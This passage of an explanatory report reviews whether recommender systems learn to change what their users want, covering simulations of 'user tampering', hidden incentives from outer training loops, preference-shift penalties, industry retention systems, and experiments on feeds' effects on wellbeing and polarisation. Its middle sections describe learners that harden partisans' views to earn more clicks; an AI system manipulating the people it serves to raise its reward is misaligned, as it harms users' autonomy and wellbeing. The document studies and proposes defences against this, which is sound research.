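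Another question is whether feeds cause the harm people blame on them. Crook's conditions require that acting against one's goals does damage and that a less capable system would have done less damage. Someone who holds the design view can agree that social media harms people but attribute the harm to notifications, endless scrolling or what other users post. Separating these causes requires experiments that change only the ranking.

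The last question is whether a separate class would change what anyone does. On Crook's theory, people should be told that they are dealing with a partly agential system, which a general product-safety rule might never require. On the design view, regulators can already act on the interface and the business model without deciding what kind of AI is involved. If the relevant class is systems rewarded by their users' reactions, a rule written only for feeds would not cover a chatbot trained to bring people back.

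## Do recommenders learn to change what their users want?

Russell's argument about feeds rests on three claims: that feeds change what their users want, that these changes raise the feed's reward, and that training selects a feed because it makes them. Each can be true without the next. A feed might give somebody a taste for three-hour lectures and get fewer clicks as a result. It might also gain reward from a taste it created by accident, so that changing the user was only a side effect. Only the third claim, if true, would make changing preferences a goal under the causal definition of an agent, which tests whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects.

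### Why the length of the horizon matters

A learner trained for the long term searches for the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ sets the weight given to later rewards. Suppose every click earns a reward of 1 and γ is 1, so nothing is discounted. A user clicks on item A, a cooking video, with probability 0.4 every time. The user clicks on item B, a conspiracy video, with probability 0.1 the first time. Seeing it raises the user's click rate on similar videos to 0.6 afterwards.

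| Number of recommendations | Expected clicks, always A | Expected clicks, always B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 5.5 |

Showing B first loses 0.3 clicks, but each later recommendation gains 0.2, so B's total overtakes A's at the third recommendation. If the visits go on indefinitely and γ is below 1, the later gains add up to 0.2γ / (1 − γ), which exceeds the initial loss of 0.3 when γ is above 0.6.

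The total counts only clicks, so it would be the same if B were an astronomy video and the user had never come across the subject.

Three kinds of learner treat this user differently:

- A myopic predictor shows whatever has the best chance of a click now, which is A. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes this as common practice in the industry. If the feed happens to run out of cooking videos and shows B, the user's history changes, the predicted click rate for B rises to 0.6, and the feed shows B from then on.
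- A bandit, named after the slot machine, tries different options to find out which pays best. The standard kind assumes that its choices reveal an option's payoff without altering it. It tries B out of uncertainty, sees the clicks climb and stays with B.
- A reinforcement learner with a long horizon gives the first showing of B credit for the clicks that follow. It shows B to each new user because of what B does to them.

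The myopic predictor, the bandit and the long-horizon learner can all end up showing conspiracy videos to a person who now likes them, so it is hard to tell from the final feed how it got there. But they treat new users differently. The myopic predictor always shows the video a new user is most likely to click. The bandit sometimes shows less likely ones, but only until it has enough data. The long-horizon learner keeps doing so however much data it has, and somebody with access to the system could look for that pattern.

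### An outer loop can undo a short horizon

Making a recommender myopic, so that it counts only results within a short period, seems like an easy way to stop it from learning to change its users. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested how reliably this works. They call an incentive "hidden" if some behaviour would improve a learner's results but the learner acts as though it wouldn't. Myopia hides the incentive to change users because the benefits arrive after the period ends. Krueger and colleagues suspected that an outer loop, a second process that compares learners and keeps the best, could still produce learners that act on the incentive.

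Their main outer loop was population-based training, in which several learners train side by side. At regular intervals, copies of the best-performing fifth replace the worst-performing fifth, and the process randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate.

They first tried this on two very small problems, which they call unit tests. In one of them, a learner plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move and receives these rewards:

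| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains 0.5 immediately and lowers the next move's reward by 1. A learner that always defects therefore averages −0.5, and one that always cooperates averages 0. With the discount factor γ set to 0, the learner should ignore the next move and defect, and ordinary training almost always produced that result. With population-based training and a large population, learners often cooperated. No individual learner gave any weight to future rewards, but those that happened to cooperate scored better, and the outer training loop copied them.

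Setting γ to 0 sometimes failed to prevent cooperation, even without an outer loop. Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that estimates the value of each action from experience, settled on cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. The learner usually repeated its last move, so most of its cooperative moves followed cooperation and earned 0, while most of its defections followed defection and earned −0.5. Because it averaged these rewards, it valued cooperating about as highly as defecting.

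Krueger and colleagues proposed a fix called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner gets the benefits of any investment it makes. In the unit tests, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training, although cooperation still reached 20% in one set-up with ten learners.

They then simulated news recommendation with several types of user and article. They programmed the simulated users to become more interested in every topic they saw, and to be more likely to return if they liked the top article. Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also made users' interests drift sooner and further. Among recommenders with the same accuracy, population-based training increased the drift only when accuracy was above 60%, and reduced the drift when accuracy was lower. Context swapping did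 not work in this setting.

Krueger and colleagues stress that users' preferences shift in their simulation "by construction", so it is not evidence that feeds change people. They found that, if people do change, a process that selects the best-performing recommenders can favour those that change people more, even when the measure of success stays the same.

### A learner that hardens partisans and then serves them

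Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) define "user tampering" in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. A recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect later preferences. This comparison distinguishes a feed that tampers from one that merely follows changing tastes, even if both pass through the same stages.

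In the simulation, a recommender makes 30 recommendations in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and gets a reward of 1 for every click. The discount factor is 0.999, so the last click counts almost as much as the first. One of the five users, the "strong left" user, starts with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing posts and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Whenever a left- or right-wing user sees a post from the other side, their chance of clicking on their own side's posts goes up on average, to a maximum of 75%. This rule draws on research in which exposure to opposing views made some people more partisan.

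Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a Q-learning recommender on these users and then ran 10,000 evaluation episodes with each. With left-wing users it followed a pattern:

1. For roughly the first quarter of the episode, it mostly tried centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed what kind of user it had.
2. In the second quarter it mainly showed right-wing posts, although these users seldom clicked on them.
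3. In the second half it mainly showed left-wing posts, which the users now clicked on more often than at the start.

It did the reverse with right-wing users. It also treated partisans who were not part of its training the same way. The centrist user, whom the rule did not affect, got posts that matched their initial tastes.

In the second stage, the recommender gives up some clicks to gain more later, as in the worked example. Suppose each right-wing post multiplies the strong-left user's 40% click rate by 1.2, a figure chosen only for illustration. Four right-wing posts then raise the rate to the 75% maximum. Showing them loses 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 expected clicks, but if all 26 remaining posts are left-wing, they get 26 × 0.35 = 9.1 more expected clicks than they otherwise would.

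This result followed largely from the set-up. Under the rule for how users respond, hardening partisans' views increased the learner's reward, and Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a simple form of Q-learning, without deep networks, because it provably converges on the best policy. The learner still had to discover the rule from clicks and work out which users it applied to. Kasirzadeh and Evans did not show that the deep networks used in industry would find the same strategy, or that real users respond as the rule assumes.

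A crude alternative earned a similar reward. It recommended at random for the first third of the episode and then stuck with whichever source had the best record. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the tampering policy when a less manipulative one would have done about as well. But the comparison doesn't show how much reward a recommender could earn without making users more partisan, because the alternative also made partisans more partisan, though only by chance. Ten random choices among three sources include about three posts from the opposing side.

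### Estimating preference shift before deployment

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes how a company could estimate, before releasing a new recommender, how it would change users' preferences. The company trains a model on records of what users saw and chose. The model infers each user's changing preferences from those choices, and the company can then use it to simulate how the same users would change under the new recommender.

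A company also needs a way to tell harmful changes from harmless ones. Carroll and colleagues picked two reference points that they consider fairly safe, without trying to define a good change. One is the preferences a user started with, and the other is the preferences the user would have developed under a recommender that chose items at random. They then asked how much the items the user picked would have been worth under each of these sets of preferences. If a feed has changed what the user wants, those items score well under the new preferences but badly under both reference points.

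Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle, all starting near 130°. They made users' choices less random near two other points, 80° and 270°, so a recommender could raise engagement by shifting users' preferences to where they were easier to serve. The next table gives total scores over an episode for policies trained and tested with full knowledge of how the simulated users change.

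| | Engagement | Value to the initial self | Value to the self under a random feed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning produced the most engagement, but the items people chose would have had no value to them under their initial preferences. The myopic policy pushed users in the same direction, though less far, which supports the distinction between a system that changes people and one that is selected for changing them. Adding the two reference scores to the objective largely corrected the problem but reduced the reinforcement learner's engagement by about 30%. Few companies would consider that loss slight, as Carroll and colleagues do.

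The method still worked when the policies were trained on the estimated model of users instead of the true one. The penalised policy scored 15.52 and the unpenalised one 3.36. However, the estimated model gave the unpenalised policy a score of 7.17, more than twice its true score. A company relying on such a model would rank the two policies correctly but underestimate how much damage the worse one did.

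Carroll and colleagues say they designed the environment so that a reinforcement learner would act on its incentive to manipulate users. They also assumed they knew the rule people use to choose between items, although their estimates held up fairly well when that rule was somewhat wrong. The experiment therefore supports their measuring method more than it shows how large the problem is.

### What companies have published

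All three simulations needed users whose wants could change and a process that rewarded changing them. Whether deployed feeds have such a process depends on what their makers train them to maximise.

According to *Agentic AI: User Empowerment or Foreclosure?* (2026), YouTube changed its main targets around 2011–2012 from click-through rate to watch time and session length. Targeting watch time alone doesn't make a recommender optimize for the long term, because it can predict how long someone will watch one video without accounting for what they watch later. Session length covers a longer period, since one video can affect whether the user watches another. YouTube and Meta also use reinforcement learning, but this doesn't show how far ahead their systems optimize, because reinforcement learning can also be limited to immediate rewards.

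The most detailed description of a long-horizon feed comes from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, trained a system to minimise the time that passes before users come back. If T₁ is the gap after the first session, T₂ the gap after the second and so on, the system tries to reduce

T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

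with γ at 0.95. A gap about 14 sessions from now therefore still counts half as much as the next one. The system does not choose videos directly. Each time the app requests more videos, it sets the weights on eight predicted responses, including watch time, likes and comments, and the six videos with the highest weighted scores go to the user. In the six-step feed, people choose those weights. Here the learner chooses them, separately for each request, and people choose only the quantity that the weights should improve.

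In a live test, Cai and colleagues compared this system with one that searched for good weights by trial and error. Users given this system came to open the app more often than the comparison group. The gap grew gradually until day 80, then sharply, and levelled off at 0.45% after day 100. The number of daily users ended up 0.2% higher. These effects are small, but Kuaishou treats a 0.1% change in daily users as statistically significant, and it adopted the system.

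A separate simulator test suggests that the long horizon contributed only part of the gain. A basic version with γ at 0 produced an average return time of 2.001 days. Raising γ to 0.9 cut this by 2%, to 1.961 days, and the other refinements in the full system lowered it to 1.892. Even with γ at 0, the learner's objective included the time until the user's next visit, so it covered a longer period than a click predictor's.

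Cai and colleagues measured people's visits but not their tastes. People may have returned sooner because the feed had changed what they wanted or because it had become better at finding what they already liked. The slow rise over 100 days could reflect gradual habit formation, but it could also reflect the model's continued learning throughout the test.

Another Kuaishou system, described in the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), uses reinforcement learning without a long horizon. Its model generates recommendations instead of scoring a list of candidates. During training, it produces a group of possible videos for a user, and a second model scores each one for predicted engagement. Training then makes the model more likely to generate the videos that score above the group's average and less likely to generate the others. This part of the training is myopic for the purposes of Russell's argument,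 because the reward for a video doesn't depend on anything the user does afterward.

Pinterest, an app for collecting images, has added longer-term rewards to recommendation models that need not use reinforcement learning. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) start from an ideal objective that counts whether a user returns after each recommendation, with later returns given less weight. Returns are too rare and too delayed to train on directly, so the researchers looked for behaviour within a session that tends to precede a return.

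The best signs came from "rabbit holes", in which a user opens one image, moves on to related ones and saves some. Users who opened and saved an image on the home feed were expected to view 7.80 more screens of content, compared with 4.45 for those who were merely on the home feed. Users also tended to return sooner after longer sessions. The median time to the next visit was about 2.7 hours shorter after sessions of more than 20 minutes than after sessions below that length. Pinterest now rewards its ranking models for later saves, downloads and screenshots in the same session, giving less weight to more distant ones. It also penalises images that users open for less than a second.

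Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these links are observational. Keen users may both save more and return sooner, whatever the feed shows them. Their live experiments found improvements in engagement and retention, and Pinterest has put the rewards into its home feed, related images, search and notifications. The training signal ends with the session, but the company chose it because it predicts what happens afterwards.

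Some designers explicitly model habit formation. *Impatient Bandits* describes earlier work by Maystre and colleagues, who assumed that recommendations satisfy listeners in the long run by helping them form recurring habits with particular items. Their system includes a "stickiness" model that predicts how strong a listener's habit with an item will become. Such a habit can form around a weekly podcast the listener enjoys or one they dislike but can't stop listening to.

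X, formerly Twitter, has released source code for its algorithm. The announcement on 20 January 2026 described a model adapted from the Grok language model that ranks posts by predicted engagement, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). X explains in the documentation that a post's final score is a weighted combination of the predicted probabilities, the same design as the six-step feed. An update on 15 May added a way to run the process from start to finish (X, 2026). Outsiders can therefore see that the score is based on predicted responses to the post itself, but they can't tell from the formula why X chose those weights or what it measured when it decided to keep a new version.

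### Selection through live tests

That decision matters because Krueger and colleagues found that an outer loop, which selects between versions of a model, can favour changing users even when the model itself is entirely myopic. Companies usually give a new version of a feed to a random group of users, compare the results with the old version and keep the better one. If the comparison lasts for weeks and measures retention, any change in users that brings them back counts in favour of the version that caused it.

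Kuaishou's feed has a loop of this kind. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a live test in feeds with 400 million daily users, measured mainly by total time in the app and seven-day retention. The new version raised likes, follows, comments and shares by 9.6% to 29.2%. It also cut views of videos with little history on the platform by 44.7% in the main app and 36.7% in a lighter version. The people running the test reported this drop as something to consider, whereas an automatic outer loop would have responded only to the score.

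This kind of selection is probably weaker at a company than in Krueger and colleagues' simulations, where 20 recommenders competed and the outer loop acted every ten steps. A company compares far fewer versions, and most differ in ways unrelated to changing users. But its tests can detect effects of a fraction of a percent, and it may repeat the process for years. It is still unknown how much preference shift this selection has favoured in practice.

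Narrowing people's interests is also not always the best way to retain them, contrary to what Russell's argument would suggest. In another test at Kuaishou, *ConAlign* (2026) changed how the feed balances users' established interests against other material, for 10% of traffic. Daily users rose by 0.069% (95% confidence interval 0.01% to 0.13%), the feed became more varied, and users gave positive feedback in more categories. In this case, a company selecting for retention could have ended up with users whose tastes were broader and harder to predict.

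### Sleep reminders that kept people awake

A randomised experiment shows how a feed can change users' behaviour and benefit from the change without anyone selecting for that result. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a campaign that one of China's largest short-video platforms ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and they should sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform added a small bonus to these videos' ranking scores for a random 10% of users. The bonus stopped once a user had received one reminder.

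Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group received a reminder, versus 2% of the second. People in the first group spent 14.75% more time on the app late at night during the campaign and 2.18% more overall. Their use remained higher for weeks after the bonus ended.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content. Because it rarely showed them any, it collected little evidence that they would like it, and so it kept showing them little. The reminders broke this cycle because people responded to the celebrities, and the data from those responses led the recommender to show them more entertainment of the same kind.

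On this account, users already had the preference, and the lasting effect came from a change in the recommender, not in the people. Some users may instead have acquired a taste for celebrity videos during the campaign, which is hard to rule out because either process would produce the same clicks. Randomisation shows that the campaign caused the extra use, but the platform did not randomise whether the recommender could learn from it. If the platform had erased what the recommender learned during the campaign for half of the treated users, any remaining difference between that half and the control group would have suggested that the users themselves had changed.

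The episode resembles the bandit in the worked example. The platform showed people something its ranking would normally have rejected, this increased engagement, and the system kept going. Staff had chosen the videos to reduce use, so the result can't be a case of training that selected for ways to change people. Evidence for the first two claims, however good, therefore doesn't establish the third.

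### Removing the incentive

One family of remedies is meant to stop a learner from benefiting when it changes its users. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by manipulating it. Political opinions are an example. No company could specify which opinions its users should have, so Farquhar and colleagues prefer to give the system no incentive to influence them.

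They illustrate the idea with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, next to a river. An ordinary learner pushes the person into the water and takes the short path. Under a path-specific objective, the learner calculates its reward as though the person were still standing there. It gains nothing by pushing, so it takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the learner takes the short path. It responds to changes in the delicate part of the world but doesn't cause them for its own benefit.

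In the worked example, the objective would calculate later clicks as though the conspiracy video had not affected the user. B would be worth 0.1 on every showing and A 0.4, so A would have the higher total over any number of steps. If the user became interested in conspiracies through a friend, the feed could still start showing conspiracy videos.

The calculation requires estimating how the user's preferences would have developed otherwise. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted default policy, assuming a simple rule for how preferences evolve, or holding them fixed. Everitt's earlier proposal, which Kenton and colleagues criticised, holds preferences fixed by rewarding clicks predicted from a user's original opinions.

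In Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, all three versions reduced the drift in users' interests without much loss of accuracy, and training took less than 15% longer. Some drift remained because users in this simulation become more interested in whatever they see. Even completely random recommendations changed them, and accurate recommendations changed them faster because they repeated the same topics. Farquhar and colleagues describe how this could matter outside a simulation. The content that best fits somebody's present outlook might also radicalise them, even if the feed has no incentive to do so.

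Experiments alone cannot measure these effects over more than one step. A company would need to know how a person would have responded if a recommendation had affected everything except their tastes. No trial can put a real person in that position, so the company has to use a simulation or make further assumptions.

Krueger and colleagues distinguish having no incentive to change people's preferences from having an incentive to preserve them. A path-specific objective aims to remove the incentive to change preferences, while Carroll and colleagues' penalty on preference shift creates some incentive to preserve them. The penalty can therefore limit side effects that a path-specific objective would not, but it may also discourage changes that the user would welcome.

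### Separating induced change from natural change

Both remedies need a baseline for how people would have changed without the feed's influence. Using a person's initial preferences is simple, but it means treating every change as suspect. If somebody takes up the guitar, a feed based on last year's preferences will keep leaving out guitar lessons. Kasirzadeh and Evans make the same objection with the example of a user who becomes interested in politics independently, and they conclude that there is no quick fix.

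Carroll and colleagues would ideally judge recommenders against how preferences would evolve if people could see and take in everything on offer, without a feed selecting for them. Nobody can observe that, so they use random recommendations instead. But random recommendations also influence users, as the drift under them in Farquhar and colleagues' experiment shows. A random feed would also reflect whatever people upload most, so on a platform full of gambling clips, it would make an interest in gambling look natural.

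The sleep reminders also raise the problem of which behaviour to treat as the natural baseline. If users already wanted celebrity videos, then the earlier feed, which seldom showed them, was keeping their tastes from changing. Their discovery of these videos counts as manipulation if the baseline is behaviour under that feed, but if the baseline is behaviour after the campaign, the old feed was the distortion. Click records can't show which baseline is right, though asking users what they want from the app, and whether they are glad of the change, would provide some independent evidence.

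Designers must separately choose which changes to protect against. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' interests as delicate, but not their loyalty (their tendency to come back), because they considered it fair for a service to earn loyalty by being good. As they intended, their methods hardly affected how loyalty changed. But Cai and colleagues trained their system specifically to make people come back sooner. Protecting users' tastes would not remove that system's incentive to build habits.

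## What feeds do to attention and wellbeing

A feed could make people unhappier or more distracted without changing what they want. It might keep them up late with the kind of videos they already liked, or show them friends who seem to be having a better time. To look for such effects, some researchers have had people stop using a platform, or compared places with and without it. Others have kept people on the platform and changed only how it ranks posts.

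Someone who gives up Instagram loses its ranking of posts, but also friends' photographs, notifications and a reason to pick up the phone. Any change in mood is a platform effect, and the ranking may have caused much of it or none. Someone who switches from a ranked feed to a newest-first one loses only the ranking, so a change in mood would be a ranking effect. Crook's third condition, that a less capable system would have done less damage, is about ranking effects, but most experiments that measured mood tested whole platforms.

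### Giving up a platform

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) ran a trial in the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They asked 2,743 Facebook users how much they would want to be paid to stay off the platform and kept the 1,661 who would accept less than $102. They paid a randomly chosen group of these users to deactivate their accounts, and more than 90% of that group complied.

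Deactivation improved an overall index of wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.04. A standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person's score lies from the average. Happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety all improved, while loneliness barely changed. The researchers also texted people daily to ask about their mood, but the differences in their answers were too small to distinguish from chance.

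Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues worked with Meta to repeat the experiment on a much larger scale in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (2025). Their two trials covered 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They paid 27% of each sample to stay off the app for the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, and the rest to stay off for only the first of those weeks. The comparison measures the effect of five extra weeks off the app.

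Participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. The combined score improved by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and by 0.041 for Instagram. The Facebook result is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). The Instagram result has a p-value of 0.016 by itself, but this rises to 0.14 after adjusting for the 61 outcomes in the research plan, most of them political.

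An effect of 0.06 standard deviations would move a user from the 50th percentile to the 52.4th. A randomly chosen person who had left Facebook would score better than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 51.7% of the time, compared with 50% if leaving had no effect. Averaged over both apps and all three questions, the change is equivalent to 3.8% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Therapy, mindfulness and other psychological interventions improve wellbeing by 0.27 standard deviations on average. Five weeks without Facebook had about 22% of that effect, and five weeks without Instagram had about 15%.

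These results come from adult volunteers who were willing to leave for the money offered. Only about 1 in 500 of the Facebook users Meta invited ended up in the main analysis. Participants also left while most of their friends stayed.

The trials differ on what people did with the time they gained. In 2018, people reported spending more time offline, for example watching television alone or seeing friends and family. In 2020, the researchers tracked app use on some participants' phones. Leaving Facebook cut people's time on it by 37 minutes a day but their total app use by only 9 minutes. People who left Instagram showed no clear reduction in total app use. They moved to apps such as TikTok, YouTube, Twitter and Snapchat. The Instagram trial therefore compares Instagram with a mixture of other apps, several of which also have engagement-tuned feeds. If all those feeds were equally harmful,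 a trial like this would find no effect from leaving one of them.

### Facebook's arrival at colleges

Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, studied a period when people had few such substitutes. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread to other US colleges in stages until September 2006. The researchers combined its arrival dates at 775 colleges with a national survey of students' health, then compared changes in mental health at colleges that gained access with changes over the same period at colleges whose access stayed the same.

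Suppose the share of students with depression rises from 25% to 28% at colleges that gain access to Facebook and from 25% to 26% at the others. The method attributes the 2-point difference to Facebook, assuming both groups would have followed the same trend without it. The actual estimate was also about 2 points, from a baseline of 25%. On a broader index of poor mental health, based on 359,827 survey responses, students' scores worsened by 0.085 standard deviations (standard error 0.033), about 22% of the effect of losing a job.

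The most likely cause is that students compared themselves unfavourably with each other. The effect was larger for students who might feel left out, such as those who lived off campus or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority. Facebook's arrival also changed how much students thought their peers drank. Braghieri and colleagues found no significant evidence that students' internet use had become disruptive.

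Facebook had no news feed in these years. It also lacked general photo sharing, according to *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a post on a statistics blog. The study therefore can't measure the effect of ranking, but it is good evidence that a social platform can harm mental health without a recommender. This supports the design view, that much of the harm comes from things other than AI. A recommender added later could still have increased the harm.

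The next table gives the four main estimates of platform effects. The intervals are approximate.

| | Sample analysed | Period | Harm from the platform, in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 trial | 1,661 people | 4 weeks | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.17 |
| Facebook, 2020 trial | 17,802 people | 5 extra weeks | 0.060 | 0.03 to 0.09 |
| Instagram, 2020 trial | 13,480 people | 5 extra weeks | 0.041 | 0.01 to 0.07 |
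| Facebook's arrival at colleges | 359,827 responses | Up to 2½ years | 0.085 | 0.02 to 0.15 |

Results from smaller experiments vary much more. Allcott and Gentzkow's group found seven earlier trials in which people gave up social media for at least a week. The estimated benefits ranged from 0.02 standard deviations in a trial with 151 people to 0.47 in one with 140. The average, which gave more weight to more precise trials, was 0.11.

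### Benefits and differences between users

People who left Facebook in 2018 also spent 15% less time on news, and their score on an index of news knowledge fell by 0.19 standard deviations. Their political views became less polarised, by 0.16 standard deviations on another index. Some said they had been less stressed and had gone back to reading or playing the piano. But one self-described introvert, who used Facebook for much of their social life, reported feeling "very cut off from people that I like".

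People seem to value Facebook highly, since they asked for a median of $100 and a mean of $180 to give it up for four weeks. After four weeks away, those who had left asked for up to 14% less to stay off for another four. Yet about 80% of them said that leaving had been good for them. Allcott and colleagues leave open whether answers about wellbeing or prices better measure what is good for people.

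The effects may be larger for some groups than on average. In the 2020 Instagram trial, women aged 18 to 24 improved by 0.111 standard deviations (p = 0.002), more than twice as much as any other group. For Facebook, people aged 35 and over seemed to benefit most. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, and the differences among the four Instagram groups could be due to chance (p = 0.062). They found no clear difference between heavy and light users, or between people who started in a better or worse mood.

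At the colleges, Facebook did the most harm to students whose age, sex and other fixed characteristics made mental illness more likely. Among these students, depression diagnoses, therapy for depression and antidepressant use all rose significantly. An average effect of 0.085 standard deviations can therefore include serious harm to a minority.

### Changing only the ranking

Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, replaced the ranked feeds of randomly chosen users with newest-first ones for three months around the 2020 US election. The experiment covered 23,391 people on Facebook and 21,373 on Instagram. People with newest-first feeds spent much less time on the apps. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but fewer uncivil posts on Facebook. The switch did not significantly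 change how polarised they were or how much they knew about politics.

This result seems to count against Russell's claim that ranking makes people more extreme, but there are two reasons for caution. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta had temporarily changed its ranking around the election to reduce misinformation, so the ranked feed was not the usual one. The participants had also used ranked feeds for years, and removing the ranking may not have reversed its earlier effects.

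In a later experiment, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to a ranked or a newest-first feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched from the newest-first feed to the ranked one used X more, and their opinions moved in a conservative direction. For example, the share who prioritized issues that Republicans care about rose by about 5 percentage points. Users who switched from the ranked feed to the newest-first one showed no comparable change in the other direction.

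The researchers' explanation is that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the ranking was removed. That could also help explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect on attitudes. But the X experiment found no significant effect on party identification or hostility towards the other party, so it doesn't support the more specific claim that feeds drive people to extremes. It also doesn't show that X's system had learned to change opinions, which would require the kind of evidence that the simulations of preference shift were designed to produce.

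#### What users say they want

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) compared Twitter's ranking with users' judgements. In February 2023, the researchers collected the posts that the ranked feed would show to each of 806 users, along with the newest posts from accounts those users followed. The users then rated both sets. The study made no long-term change to their feeds.

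In the ranked feed, 62% of political posts expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards the other side, compared with 52% and 38% in the newest-first feed. Users slightly preferred the ranked posts overall, but they did not prefer the ranked political posts, the subject that most worries critics of ranking.

*Large Language Models … Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) offers terms for this gap. Revealed preferences are the choices people make among the options they notice. Considered preferences are the choices they would make with good information, more options and enough self-control. People who dislike angry arguments may still click on them. The survey answers in Milli and colleagues' study only approximate considered preferences, because people rate posts quickly too. When Milli and colleagues simulated a feed based on those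 answers, it contained less anger but also fewer posts from the other political side.

#### Ranking and mood

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) tested feed ranking without a platform's help. Their browser extension used a language model to identify posts on X that expressed hostility to political opponents or support for undemocratic actions. It then moved these posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign.

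Seeing fewer of these posts warmed people's feelings towards the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, and seeing more cooled them by about as much. People who saw more also reported more anger and sadness while using the feed. This is some of the most direct evidence that ranking affects mood, but the study covered only one type of post and passing emotions, and it didn't compare an engagement-tuned feed with one that isn't.

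| | What differed | People | Length | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Ranked or newest-first, Facebook and Instagram | 23,391 and 21,373 | 3 months | Not a main outcome |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranked or newest-first, X | Nearly 5,000 | 7 weeks | Not a main outcome |
| Milli and colleagues | Posts from both kinds of feed, Twitter | 806 | No follow-up | Satisfaction with posts and feelings about them |
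| Piccardi and colleagues | More or fewer hostile political posts, X | 1,256 | 10 days | Anger and sadness during use |

None of these experiments was designed to measure lasting changes in mental health, and one that was would have to be very large. Suppose ranking accounts for half of the improvement of 0.06 standard deviations that people saw without Facebook in 2020. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.03, a simple trial would need about 17,000 people with a ranked feed and 17,000 without. Good measurements of mood before the trial would reduce that number, but few researchers could recruit so many people without a platform's cooperation.

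Without such a trial, the dispute between the design view and its opponents remains unsettled. Lazar and colleagues strongly criticize today's recommenders, but they describe the rigorous evidence that recommenders cause social harm as mixed. They also point out that newest-first feeds make users search through everything themselves, and make long discussions harder to follow when participants live in different time zones.

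### Time, self-control and concentration

The complaint that feeds damage people's attention can mean that people spend too long on them, that people can't stop when they want to, or that people become less able to concentrate on anything else. The evidence is strongest for the first claim and weakest for the third.

#### Time spent

Ranking increases use. In Guess and colleagues' experiment, people with newest-first feeds spent roughly a fifth less time on Facebook and a tenth less on Instagram. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, replaced personalised ranking with randomly chosen posts for a large group of users on an Indian short-video app. Their exposure to toxic posts fell by 27%, mainly because the people most interested in such posts used the app less. Survey answers suggested that some of them had moved to other platforms.

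Interface features can have a similar effect without any change in ranking. *An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors* (Schaffner and colleagues, 2025) studied 76 American Netflix users. Turning off autoplay, which starts the next episode automatically, reduced how long they watched per session and per day. The sample was small and Netflix is not a social feed, but the result supports the design view's point that a regulator could reduce use without changing the recommender.

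More time is not necessarily a harm. A better library would also keep its visitors longer.

#### Self-control

Evidence of a self-control problem must show that people use a feed more than they think they should. Lazar and colleagues call the ability involved "attentional agency", meaning "the deliberate, reasons-responsive allocation of attention". They argue that recommenders weaken this ability but don't remove it, because these systems learn from quick, automatic reactions and are hard for users to steer.

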